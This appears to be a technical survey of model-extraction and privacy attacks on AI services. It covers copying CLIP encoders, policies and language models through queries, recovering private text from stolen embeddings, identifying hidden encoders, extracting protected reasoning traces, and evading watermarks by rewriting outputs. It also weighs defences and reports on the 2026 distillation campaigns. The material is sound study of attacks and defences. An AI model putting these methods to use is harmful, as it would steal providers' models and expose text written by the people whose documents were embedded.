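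| Loss added to the CLIP loss | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---:|
| None | 30.6% |
| Matching the teacher's image-text scores | 31.9% |
| Contrasting student vectors with the teacher's vectors of the other modality | 33.1% |
| Squared error on image and text vectors | 34.2% |
| All three | 34.9% |

The teacher scored 37.0%. Methods that brought the student's vectors closer to the teacher's tended to give higher accuracy. Because the CLIP loss was always present, the experiment can't show whether squared error alone would preserve the link between two newly trained encoders. Xu and colleagues used squared error alone, but with a fixed text encoder.

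Matching the teacher's scores worked best in *TinyCLIP* but added little in *CLIP-KD*, and tuning may be part of the reason. In *MobileCLIP2*, Faghri, Vasu and colleagues (2025) matched the teachers' scores without any CLIP loss and raised ImageNet accuracy from 49.9% to 59.5%, using a set of about 12 million images with captions. They multiplied the cosines by a scale factor before turning them into probabilities, and found that the best factor ranged from 50 to 90 depending on the teacher and wasn't the one the teacher had learned in its own training.

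Score matching needs only image-text scores, so in principle it could work on a service that returns scores but no vectors. Xu and colleagues leave that kind of extraction to future work.

More recent distillation methods add further losses. *CLIP-RD* (2026) builds on *CLIP-KD* by also preserving relations among vectors, both within and across modalities. *MLLMCLIP* (2026) trains a CLIP student on the internal features of a multimodal language model, which a service normally wouldn't reveal to someone copying its model. Starting from the teacher's weights also helps. In *TinyCLIP*, a student that began with half of them reached 54.0% on ImageNet after one pass through the data, compared with 37.8% for one trained from scratch. An outsider could instead start from a public CLIP model, though the benefit would depend on how closely that model resembled the target.

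### How much data the link needs

Yang and colleagues' method also worked well with a stronger teacher trained on 400 million pairs, though the student used far less data. Trained on the same 15 million pairs, the student reached 57.5% on ImageNet, compared with 37.0% without a teacher and 72.8% for the teacher. It kept more of the teacher's ability to match photographs with captions, scoring 87% to 94% as high as the teacher on two standard test sets.

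A more accurate teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Yang and colleagues trained a small student that reached 42.6% with a teacher of 67.1% accuracy, but only 40.9% with one of 72.8%. They suggest that a small student may struggle to match a much larger teacher. *MobileCLIP* (2023) also found that more accurate CLIP models aren't necessarily better teachers.

The images and sentences needn't come in pairs. *DIME-FM* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distilled a large CLIP model using 40 million images and 28.4 million unrelated sentences. The student performed about as well as a CLIP model of similar size that OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs. Sentences describing visible things worked better than random ones. But *DIME-FM* kept the teacher's text encoder, so, like the graph study, it avoided the harder half of the problem.

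*Distilling Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that a multilingual student must also map a non-English caption to the point where the teacher places its English counterpart. A copier who had translations could use the same method to extend the link between images and text to languages in which they had never queried the target.

These amounts of data would be expensive to collect through a paid service. At the $1 per 1,000 queries that Sha and colleagues assumed, encoding 15 million images and their captions once would cost $30,000, and encoding the images and sentences in *DIME-FM* would cost about $68,000. At the same price, the 1,000 queries used to copy much of GraphCLIP's behaviour on academic graphs would cost $1. But that surrogate had an exact text encoder and chose among six to ten labels per graph, whereas the CLIP students chose among 1,000.

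## What rich outputs reveal besides the model's function

A single vector can reveal the text it represents, whereas copying a private encoder well enough to replace it could take tens of millions of vectors. The leak harms whoever wrote the text, rather than the model's owner, who loses business when someone copies the encoder. Many companies assume nobody can read embeddings, so they keep embeddings of their documents in search databases, sometimes with an outside provider that never receives the documents. Outputs can also reveal which model a company uses and how its developers trained it.

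### Recovering text from an embedding

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered text from its vector by guessing and checking, because an attacker can't run a hidden encoder backwards or try every possible sentence. They trained one language model to guess the text from the vector. The first guess usually has roughly the right meaning but the wrong words. The attack sends this guess to the encoder, and a second language model uses the difference between the new vector and the original to rewrite the guess. For example, the hidden text might be "The patient left on Tuesday" and the first guess "A patient went home Thursday". The two vectors would be close but not identical, and the difference could help the second model correct the day.

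After 50 rounds of correction, the method recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from GTR-base, a public encoder. For OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, it recovered 61% of passages at 32 tokens but only 8% at about 81 tokens. The embeddings of the longer reconstructions still had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with those of the originals, so passages with very similar embeddings can still differ in wording. Morris and colleagues also tested the method on hospital notes cut to 32 tokens, with fake names in place of the patients' real ones. They recovered 89% of the full names but only 26% of the notes word for word.

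These results have largely held up. Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems* that half of the original test passages also appeared in the training data, but removing them lowered exact recovery only from 94.4% to 92.2%. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* that the attack works best on texts of the length it was trained for. They also tried it on passwords, which have little meaning for an encoder to capture. Without special training, it recovered 36% of easy passwords and 4% of hard ones from ada-002 vectors.

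Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the method to two newer commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and to GTR-base for comparison. They used 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table shows the percentage of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

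| Kind of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

The attack stopped after five rounds and followed only one guess at a time, so an attacker who ran more rounds or followed several guesses might recover more. The health-related texts were requests to a chatbot, not patient records, and many may have followed stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which a language model could sometimes complete from very little information. Elaasar and Lopes didn't run the attack without the embedding, so their figures don't separate what the embedding revealed from what the language model could have produced without it. *Information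 Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) includes this kind of control in a study of whether embeddings leak an encoder's training data. It compares how likely the attacker's model is to produce the original words with and without the embedding.

Preparing the attack takes about as much data as copying an encoder. Morris and colleagues trained on 5 million passages for GTR-base, and Elaasar and Lopes on about 8.8 million, while Tamber and colleagues used 8.7 million texts to copy commercial encoders. At 2023 prices, OpenAI would have charged only $35 to embed 5 million documents of 70 tokens each. The attacker needs to train the two models only once per encoder and can then use them on any customer's vectors.

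Newer attacks need no trained decoder and no leaked pairs of texts and vectors. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) use a general language model to propose texts and keep those whose vectors are closest to the target. Against an OpenAI encoder, *Zero2Text* (2026) scored 6.4 times as high as rival methods on a measure of shared words and word pairs, although this ratio doesn't show how much of each text it recovered. Both attacks query the encoder while working on a vector, so the attacker has to know which encoder produced it.

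### Identifying the encoder

Logits have revealed the hidden sizes of commercial language models, and a search service can reveal its encoder without showing any vectors. *Embedding Inference Attack* (July 2026) uses only the documents the service returns, without their scores or order. The attacker also needs a copy of the service's document collection, which may be public, and a list of candidate encoders that includes the right one.

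The attacker sends the service a question, runs the same question through each candidate encoder on their own copy of the documents, and discards any candidate that returns even one different document. The researchers tested 13 public encoders, treating each in turn as the hidden one. When the service returned three documents, 1,249 of 7,433 generated questions produced a different set for every encoder. With five documents, 4,547 did. An attacker choosing questions at random usually needed only a few to identify the encoder, and strings of random letters also worked.

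The study didn't test commercial encoders or vary how the service divides documents into passages. If the attacker's copy were divided differently, the attacker might discard the right encoder by mistake because it returned a different set.

The attacker learns only the encoder's name, but if the encoder is public, the name is more useful than any surrogate because the attacker can download the original. For a commercial encoder, the attacker learns which service to query when inverting stolen vectors.

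### Translating between embedding spaces

An attacker who steals a database of vectors may be unable to identify the encoder that produced them or send it queries. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the attacker can still extract information about the original text. Its method, vec2vec, translates the vectors into the space of an encoder that the attacker can run, without any examples of the same text in both spaces.

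The translator is trained to meet three conditions. A second network, trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, should be unable to do so. Translating a vector there and back should return the original, and vectors that were similar before translation should still be similar afterwards. This can work only if the two encoders arrange texts in much the same way. Jha and colleagues conjecture that encoders trained with the same objective on the same kind of data do, even when their architectures and training texts differ.

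In the main experiments, the attacker had a million vectors from each encoder, computed from different texts. For 82% to 100% of texts, depending on the pair of encoders, the translated vector was closer to the correct vector in the other space than to any of 8,191 others. For one pair, the rate fell from 92% to 81% when the attacker had only 50,000 unknown vectors, and to 1% with 10,000, so a small stolen database may be safe from this method.

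The translators were trained on Wikipedia text, and they did much worse on medical records. Between encoders built on different base models, the correct vector was the closest to the translation for 1% to 60% of records. Results for CLIP were also weaker, ranging from almost 0% to 72%. Training is unstable too, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs.

They then tried to recover the content of 50 company emails from translated vectors. For the best pairs of encoders, a language model judged that the output revealed some information about 80% of the emails. An output could meet this standard while revealing little. For an email about an expense report awaiting approval, the output was a garbled line about an upcoming expense statement, which gives away the subject but not the details.

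The translator works in both directions, which connects this leak to model extraction. An attacker could encode new text with the public model and translate the result into the unknown space, creating a rough surrogate without querying the target. Jha and colleagues don't present their method as an extraction attack. The surrogate's fidelity would probably be limited, because their translated vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.74 to 0.92 with the correct ones, too low to guarantee the same result in close decisions.

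### What a policy's actions reveal about its training

The extraction attacks on policies already infer some details about the target, such as its training algorithm or the usual range of its sensor readings. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, tried to recover the training environment. They had noticed that a program trained to navigate around obstacles kept taking the same route after they removed the obstacles. It had memorised the map, so its actions might show where the obstacles had been.

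The experiment used policies trained on 20 floor plans, each a seven-by-seven grid. The simulated robot sensed its distance from obstacles in eight directions and could move one square or stay still. The attacker could query the policy and knew its reward and some general rules, such as that walls were one square thick. A search program proposed floor plans, trained a new policy on each and compared its actions with the target's. It then combined and altered the best-matching plans and repeated the process.

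The recovered plans were correct for 95.8% of squares (about two wrong out of 49) when the target returned the probability of each action, and for 89.6% (about five wrong) when it returned only the chosen action. Proposing plans at random until time ran out gave 68.6% and 61.3%, respectively, so the policies revealed a lot about the walls.

In a second set of experiments, the attacker had to pick the target's training environment from a list of candidates. Pan and colleagues trained their own policies in every environment on the list, ran each policy in all of them, and trained a classifier to recognise the resulting pattern of rewards. They then put the target through the same tests.

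| Task | What varied | Candidates | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper | Body weight, joint friction or motor power | 6 | 81.3% | 17% |
| HalfCheetah | Body weight, joint friction or motor power | 6 | 82.3% | 17% |
| Bipedal Walker | Speed setting of the robot's body | 9 | 88.9% | 11% |
| Car racing | Friction of the road and its surroundings | 5 | 94.3% | 20% |

The attacker needs a simulator for every candidate and must be able to run the target in each one. With that access, the attacker could probably train a surrogate too. The attack is still a separate threat, because it reveals facts about a robot or building that might not be obvious from a surrogate, even one with a perfect return ratio. Pan and colleagues suggest that policies able to cope with many environments would leak less, but they didn't test this.

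*Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) deals with observers who use inverse reinforcement learning to infer an agent's private reward function from its behaviour. This method looks for a reward that would explain the observed actions. Someone copying the agent could also use the inferred reward function, since Chen and colleagues' attack required a way to measure reward.

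Other attacks, called membership inference, try to determine whether a particular recording was in the training data. *Differentially Private Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a 2023 attack that exploits the connections between successive steps in a recording. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) extends this kind of attack to large robot models and reports strong results for attackers who see only the generated actions. Its attacks use signals such as the size of the model's action errors and how the actions change over time. Robot recordings can come from homes and hospitals, so confirming that one was in the training data may expose the people in it. The same test could help owners of recordings find out whether someone trained on them without permission.

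Robot models that nobody appears to have extracted through queries still leak information about their training data, so how hard a model is to extract is a poor guide to how private its training data is.

### Whether longer vectors leak more

A vector's length rarely sets a hard limit on how much text it can hold. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 32-token passage contains at most about 480 bits, while a vector of 256 32-bit numbers has 8,192 bits. Whether an attacker can recover the passage depends more on what the encoder's training preserved and how precisely the numbers record it.

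Zhuang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on length. They trained several versions of a search encoder called DPR and a new inversion attack for the different designs. The table compares some of these versions with two existing encoders on 32-token passages. The last column shows how often the top ten search results contained the answer to a question.

| Encoder | Numbers in vector | Exact recovery | Answer in top ten |
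|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GTR-base | 768 | 90.1% | 71.8% |
| DPR, averaging all token vectors and using cosine similarity | 768 | 57.9% | 74.5% |
| DPR, standard version | 768 | 43.0% | 74.8% |
| BERT without search training | 768 | 11.7% | 10.1% |
| DPR, shortened | 256 | 5.9% | 73.1% |
| DPR, compressed to 8 bits per number | 768 | 0.0% | 74.9% |

Shortening the vector cut exact recovery from 43.0% to 5.9% and barely affected search. This supports the idea that longer vectors leak more, but the evidence comes from one encoder at two lengths. The study also reports 54.6% for what appears to be the same standard version, so results may vary by more than ten percentage points between runs. Among the uncompressed encoders that produce 768-number vectors, recovery ranged from 11.7% to 90.1%, so design matters a great deal even at the same length.

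The effect of rounding is harder to interpret. Seputis and colleagues also rounded vectors to 8 bits per number. On one collection of documents, the word-overlap score of the recovered text fell from 59.1 to 19.0 out of 100, with no loss of search quality. On short questions from the website Quora, it fell only from 35.9 to 27.3. They used inversion models trained on unrounded vectors, so an attacker who trained on rounded ones might do better. Because search quality did not drop, rounding must have moved the vectors very little. The attack may have recovered less text because it is sensitive to small changes rather than because rounding removed the information.

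Among the three encoders that Elaasar and Lopes tested, exact recovery was more common for those with longer vectors. It was most common for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, whose vectors have 1,536 numbers, followed by Mistral's encoder with 1,024 and GTR-base with 768. The encoders with longer vectors also had more training behind the first guess, with about 137,000 steps for OpenAI's, 46,000 for Mistral's and 34,000 for GTR-base. Elaasar and Lopes say that isolating the effect of length would require testing one encoder at several lengths.

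There is even less evidence for policies. Pan and colleagues recovered floor plans more accurately from action probabilities than from chosen actions, which they attribute to the extra information in the probabilities. But the two kinds of target were trained with different algorithms, and another search method reversed the result, with 71.4% for probabilities and 81.6% for chosen actions. No study seems to have changed only the number of values in a policy's action and measured what the policy leaked. For now, the claim that longer outputs leak more rests mainly on one shortened text encoder.

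## What owners can withhold, and what it costs them

Shortening one text encoder's vectors made the underlying text much harder to recover but hardly affected search, so an owner can sometimes return less without making the service much worse. Other owners can withhold little, because customers pay for the same part of the output that helps a copier.

A classifier's owner can withhold the most. The service can return only a label, such as "truck", without the probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues found that some kinds of model then take far more queries to copy. But customers can't tell a confident answer from a guess, which matters to a clinic that wants a radiologist to check doubtful cases. The protection also depends on the copier's inputs. When Shafran and colleagues used real training images as queries, a surrogate model learned about as much from labels as from probabilities.

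An embedding service can't return labels instead of vectors, because customers buy the vectors to build their own classifiers and search engines. The owner could run the search itself and return only documents, but customers would lose every other use of the vectors. Even a list of documents can be enough to identify the service's encoder if it is a public one.

A controller's owner can hide the scores behind each choice, refuse to let outsiders choose the states, or return random actions for sensor readings that never occur in normal use. But the controller still has to send commands to its motors, and a buyer can record the machine at work.

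A language-model provider can hide the reasoning that comes before an answer. It can also hide the logits, which a copier could use to compute the model's final layer. The provider still has to return text, however, and text alone has been enough for a lot of imitation.

### Noise, truncation and rounding

The owner of a classifier can distort the probabilities without changing the label. If the scores 0.81, 0.15 and 0.04 become 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35, the customer still gets "truck", but the copier learns a false ranking of the other classes. An embedding has no part that can be distorted this safely, because the customer's own classifier uses all 512 numbers. A change that misleads the copier is likely to mislead the customer as well. Dziedzic and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the existing defences were inadequate for encoders and hard to adapt to them.

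Sha and colleagues tested three ways of altering the vectors from their SimCLR encoder. The copier queried the encoder with STL10 photographs, and the customer wanted to sort STL10 photographs into ten classes. In the first test, the service added random noise with an average of zero to every number in the vectors. At the highest noise level, the customer's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 9.8%, no better than guessing. The copy's accuracy fell from 72.9% to 41.0%, which was still about four times the customer's.

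A likely reason is that the noise affects the customer twice, when training a classifier and again when classifying each new photograph. The surrogate also learns from noisy vectors, but errors that average zero partly cancel out over thousands of examples, and the surrogate's own outputs have no added noise.

In the second test, the service kept only the largest numbers in each vector and set the rest to zero. This hurt the copier more than the other two methods did, but it also made the encoder much less useful to customers. Rounding had little effect on the copier or customers. *StolenEncoder* also tested three ways of altering vectors and found that none was enough to stop its attack. Later work, including *BESA*, has weakened this kind of defence further.

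Rounding may still be worthwhile, because it made text harder to recover from vectors in the tests by Seputis and colleagues. An owner that rounds its vectors may therefore protect its customers' documents better than its own model.

### Noise that depends on the customer

The defences above treat every account alike, but B4B, a 2023 defence, adjusts the noise to how each account uses the encoder. Its designers observed that a customer with one task, such as sorting traffic signs, gets vectors from a small part of the embedding space, while someone copying the whole encoder needs vectors from most of the space.

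B4B divides the embedding space into regions and records which ones each account has reached. For example, 12 flat cuts can produce up to 4,096 regions, each defined by which side of every cut it lies on. A customer who encodes traffic signs might reach 100 regions, or about 2%, while a copier who encodes varied photographs might reach 2,000, or about 49%. The service adds little or no noise to the customer's embeddings and a lot to the copier's. The penalty depends on the variety of an account's queries rather than their number, so a customer can encode a million traffic signs with little or no loss of quality.

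B4B also transforms the vectors differently for each account. A transformation such as a rotation preserves the distances between one account's vectors, so searches and classifiers still work. Vectors from two accounts can no longer be compared directly, which makes it harder to split the copying between accounts.

This defence causes problems for some honest customers. A company that runs a general search engine encodes text on every subject, so its account would look much like a copier's. Two branches of a company with separate accounts couldn't search each other's stored vectors. But a copier with a narrow aim could stay within a small part of the space. Xu and colleagues copied much of GraphCLIP's behaviour on academic graphs with 100 to 1,000 queries about computer science papers, and a defence based on variety might not have penalised them.

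### What an owner can prove after a theft

Some defences help an owner show that a rival's model came from theirs, rather than preventing the copying. With a watermark, the owner trains the model to respond in an unusual way to a secret signal. Sha and colleagues used an encoder with a hidden backdoor that made classifiers built on it misclassify images containing a certain pattern. They then copied the encoder with Cont-Steal, using images from its own training set, CIFAR10, and tested whether the copy had the same fault. The table shows how often the watermark test succeeded, including on a clean encoder without a watermark.

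| Downstream task | Watermarked target | Copy | Clean encoder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR10 | 99.8% | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| STL10 | 99.9% | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| SVHN | 99.9% | 30.3% | 10.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.9% | 6.1% | 9.9% |

Three of the four results for the copy are close to or below those for the clean encoder, so they wouldn't prove copying. The 30.3% on house numbers looks more suspicious. But the copy scored well below the clean encoder on STL10, so these rates vary between models for reasons unrelated to copying. One clean encoder isn't enough to measure that variation. The watermark didn't carry over to the copy, probably because the copier's images never contained the secret pattern, so the target's answers didn't show how it responds to that pattern.

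This watermark had little effect on honest customers, because the watermarked encoder's accuracy was within about one percentage point of the clean encoder's on all four tasks. However, the owner has deliberately built a fault into the product, and anyone who discovered the pattern could use it to make customers' classifiers fail.

A strong response to the secret signal is good evidence that the suspect model came from the owner's, whether someone copied its answers or took its weights, because an independently trained model would be unlikely to respond that way. A weak response doesn't show that the suspect model was trained independently.

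Dataset inference leaves the model unchanged and tests a suspect model for traces of the owner's training data. *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* proposes a test for encoders, based on the idea that a copied encoder should represent images from the owner's private training set slightly differently from images that neither encoder was trained on. The owner runs both sets through the suspect encoder and uses a statistical model to estimate how likely the resulting vectors are. If the vectors for the training images are more likely on average, the test classifies the encoder as stolen. An independently trained encoder should show no such difference.

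The test doesn't affect customers, because the owner doesn't change any answers. It works only if the training set is private. If two companies trained on the same public photographs, both encoders could show the difference without any copying. A positive result links the suspect encoder to the data, not to the owner's model, so a rival that trained on the private images after getting them some other way would also test positive.

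The study reports promising results on images, but Sha and colleagues say that a copier using Cont-Steal can easily get past dataset inference. The test may therefore work against only some methods of copying. The owner also needs vectors from the suspect encoder to run this test, and needs its answers to run the watermark test, so both are unlikely to catch a rival who uses a copy only inside their own company.

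### Why so many possible texts don't prevent imitation

A language model's output space is far larger than an encoder's vectors or a robot's commands might suggest. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about 10⁴⁵⁰ different 100-token answers are possible. Text is still not very hard to imitate, so a large output space does not by itself protect a model.

In principle, a student should learn the probability p(y | x) that the teacher gives to every answer y to a prompt x. The matching loss is

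−Σ p(y | x) log q(y | x)

where q is the student's probability and the sum runs over all possible answers. Nobody could compute a sum with 10⁴⁵⁰ terms. Sequence-level distillation replaces it with a single answer that the teacher actually wrote. The student then minimises −log q(y | x) for that answer, which is the sum of −log q for each token given the ones before it.

Suppose the student gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.5. The loss is 100 × 0.69, or 69. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to about 10.5. Training doesn't have to go through the other answers one by one, because raising the probability of one token lowers the total probability of the rest. If the teacher picks answers at random from its own probabilities, the expected value of this loss equals the full sum over all answers, so training on examples serves the same goal as training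 on a complete list.

The student also usually starts from a public language model. Almost all of the 10⁴⁵⁰ strings are nonsense, and the public model already gives them tiny probabilities, so the student only has to learn how the teacher chooses among the sensible answers.

This is behaviour cloning, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Because the actions are discrete, Foster and colleagues' theory suggests that longer answers needn't be harder to copy, although it doesn't establish how many answers it would take to copy a commercial model.

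A reasoning trace gives the student more to learn from than the answer alone. If a model answers only "408" to 17 × 24, the student has to find a way of getting there. A trace might give 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, and then the total. Each step is easier to learn than the whole calculation, and the student can use the same steps on other numbers.

Anthropic measured this difference on its own model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a student trained on full reasoning traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while a student trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. The student trained on full traces solved about 43 more of the test's 500 problems. OpenAI's students also did better with exact traces than with high-level summaries in coding and defensive security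 work, according to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

These results support withholding exact traces, but they also show how much a copier can get from summaries alone. The student trained only on summaries still solved about 359 of the 500 problems. Without its score before training, we can't tell how many of those it learned to solve from the teacher.

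### The distillation campaigns of 2026

The companies that make these measurements say rivals have been collecting their models' answers on a very large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 per account. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says the campaigns concentrated on Claude's coding, tool use and agentic reasoning.

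Anthropic says that DeepSeek, besides collecting material for imitation, had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. The grades could then serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A student model trained that way can learn from the teacher without copying its texts, so comparing the two models' answers for similarity might not reveal the connection. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

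Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, which it based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this because the records are Anthropic's own. The post doesn't measure how much the three companies' models improved as a result. None of the three had responded publicly or answered press questions when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

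In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including these three. According to eSecurity Planet, the agencies attributed the earliest campaign to DeepSeek, said it had begun by late 2024, and said the companies had tried to extract chains of reasoning. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations and defended distillation as a neutral technique.

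OpenAI described a smaller operation that month, aimed at what it calls "protected reasoning", the model's internal record of working through a task. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company first noticed low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation completely, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

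OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a core part of the activity, but that it was unclear whether all the activity was connected. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment, and Johnson's article includes no reply.

### Guarding the reasoning

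Both companies have since focused on protecting the reasoning, which they can withhold while still selling the answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, says early evidence suggests its new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, specifies that this figure refers to reasoning tokens.

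许 describes methods that work at three points. Anthropic limits who can read a model's reasoning and prevents newer accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation. A classifier blocks requests that try to extract the reasoning. Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for the blocked requests. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

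A reduction of 90% to 99% is large, but it doesn't measure how much worse the resulting student models are. If the 16 million exchanges reported in February had fallen by 99%, 160,000 would have remained, about as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction is smaller if some distillers have found a method it misses.

The defences also affect honest customers. Some developers have had to change their software because they can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation. The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, and the customer still pays for those. Anthropic says it has given up "meaningful revenue" by turning away distillers, whose paid traffic ran to trillions of tokens. It adds that a company has a financial reason to do nothing, and that its own efforts could be wasted if distillers move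 to a less protected model.

Anthropic justifies the expense partly on safety grounds. It argues that distillation lets companies build models nearly as capable as the best ones and release them without comparable safeguards, so others could use them to cause serious harm in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from 20 November, also presents distillation as a safety problem.

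OpenAI's newest results come from an internal test in which its staff try to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation. O'Shei reports that they succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a big improvement against the methods tested, but a new method could do better, as the July operation did before OpenAI fixed the fault it exploited.

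O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them. When an agent works alone for hours, its reasoning is often the first sign that it has stopped following instructions, and a reader can stop it before it deletes or breaks anything. If the provider withholds the reasoning, only the provider can check it. A summary may preserve some of the customer's ability to check, but the customer can't know whether it left out the sentence that mattered. Customers can measure how much worse added noise makes an embedding service, but they may not see the harm from hidden reasoning until something goes wrong.

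### Ten defences against six attacks

A company's figures describe only its own defences against the attempts it has seen. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) compared published methods under matched conditions. In all the experiments, the copier saw only text. For the attacks, the target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a public model with 70 billion parameters, and each surrogate started as its 8-billion-parameter relative, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The copier could make 1,000 queries.

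The simplest attack, SeqKD, is sequence-level distillation. Model Leeching keeps only the final answer from each response. QEDKS starts from a few questions and adds follow-ups. The other three use more elaborate training. SODA and LoRD compare the target's answers with the surrogate's own, and GAD trains the surrogate against a discriminator, much as Chen and colleagues did with policies. The table shows average accuracy on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Similarity measures how close the two models' answers to open-ended questions are in wording and meaning, with a score of 1 for identical texts and about 0 for unrelated ones. Repetition measures how often the surrogate repeats sequences of four words or word pieces.

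| Attack | Accuracy | Similarity to target | Repetition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SeqKD | 61.1% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | 61.1% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| SODA | 61.1% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| QEDKS | 59.1% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| LoRD | 57.4% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | 55.8% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

Plain imitation worked as well as more complicated methods, whereas for encoders the choice of loss often determined whether copying worked at all. Model Leeching shows again that accuracy and fidelity are different goals. Its surrogate solved as many problems as the best of the other surrogates, but its answers hardly resembled the target's.

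The accuracy figures are limited evidence of copying. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of queries from 100 to 10,000, SeqKD's accuracy stayed about the same. The surrogate had started as a capable model, so most of its accuracy probably came from its original training. More queries sometimes made the copy worse. At 10,000 queries, the similarity scores for SeqKD and SODA fell sharply and their surrogates' outputs became more repetitive.

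To test four kinds of defence, the researchers used another pair of public models, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the target and Qwen2.5-7B as the starting surrogate. They judged each defence by its own goal.

Three of the defences, ADS, DOGe and Trace Rewriting, alter the target's answers to make them worse training material. ADS weakened QEDKS but had little effect on SeqKD or SODA. DOGe also gave mixed results. Trace Rewriting reduced performance more consistently, though only modestly. Liu and colleagues think the results vary because the attacks use the answers differently, so a change that disrupts one kind of training may have little effect on another.

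Three others inspect the incoming queries. Two, MMD and SEAT, detected the templates and follow-up questions that QEDKS generates. SeqKD's queries came from public collections of ordinary questions and looked almost the same as normal use. A stricter detector would presumably catch more of them but also block more honest customers.

The last four are meant to identify a copy after training. Three hide a statistical mark in the target's answers for a surrogate to inherit. One mark, ADFP, often left no trace in the surrogate, and another, Radioactivity, sometimes made the surrogate look less marked than one trained on ordinary answers. The fourth defense, DuFFin, compares the suspect model's answers to a set of test questions with the target's. It identified copies made with QEDKS, but for SeqKD and SODA it didn't reliably rank copies above unrelated models.

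Liu and colleagues also tested two ways a copier could rewrite the marked answers before training on them, using SeqKD as the attack. Without marks or rewriting, the surrogate's accuracy was 58.3% and its similarity score was 0.374.

| Training answers | Accuracy | Similarity to target |
|---|---:|---:|
| Marked, three methods | 56.3% to 60.3% | 0.325 to 0.377 |
| Marked, then rewritten one way | 56.1% to 56.7% | 0.140 to 0.173 |
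| Marked, then rewritten the other way | 48.6% to 51.1% | 0.035 to 0.088 |

The marks have little effect on accuracy. One marked surrogate scored two points higher than the unmarked one, so differences of that size are probably chance. Rewriting weakened the Radioactivity mark, but it also removed most of the resemblance to the target, which is a serious loss for a copier who wants a faithful copy. A copier who only wants accuracy could lose as little as two points with the milder method.

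Liu and colleagues tested the defences with only 1,000 queries, and a campaign with millions might leave stronger or weaker marks. The benchmark's best-supported finding is that a defence can succeed against one attack and fail against another, so an owner who has tested a defence against only one method of copying doesn't know how well it works against others.

### How far the evidence from text carries over

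That finding also applies to embeddings and policies. Dataset inference stopped looking promising when Sha and colleagues tested it against Cont-Steal. Returning random actions for impossible states protects a policy only if the copier doesn't know the sensors' valid range.

The evidence that imitation works applies better to some outputs than to others. For both text encoders and language models, a copier can start from a related public model, as Tamber and colleagues did with BERT. Policies that choose among a few buttons have discrete outputs, like text. Robot arms take continuous commands, which a surrogate can't match exactly, and in some systems its small errors grow.

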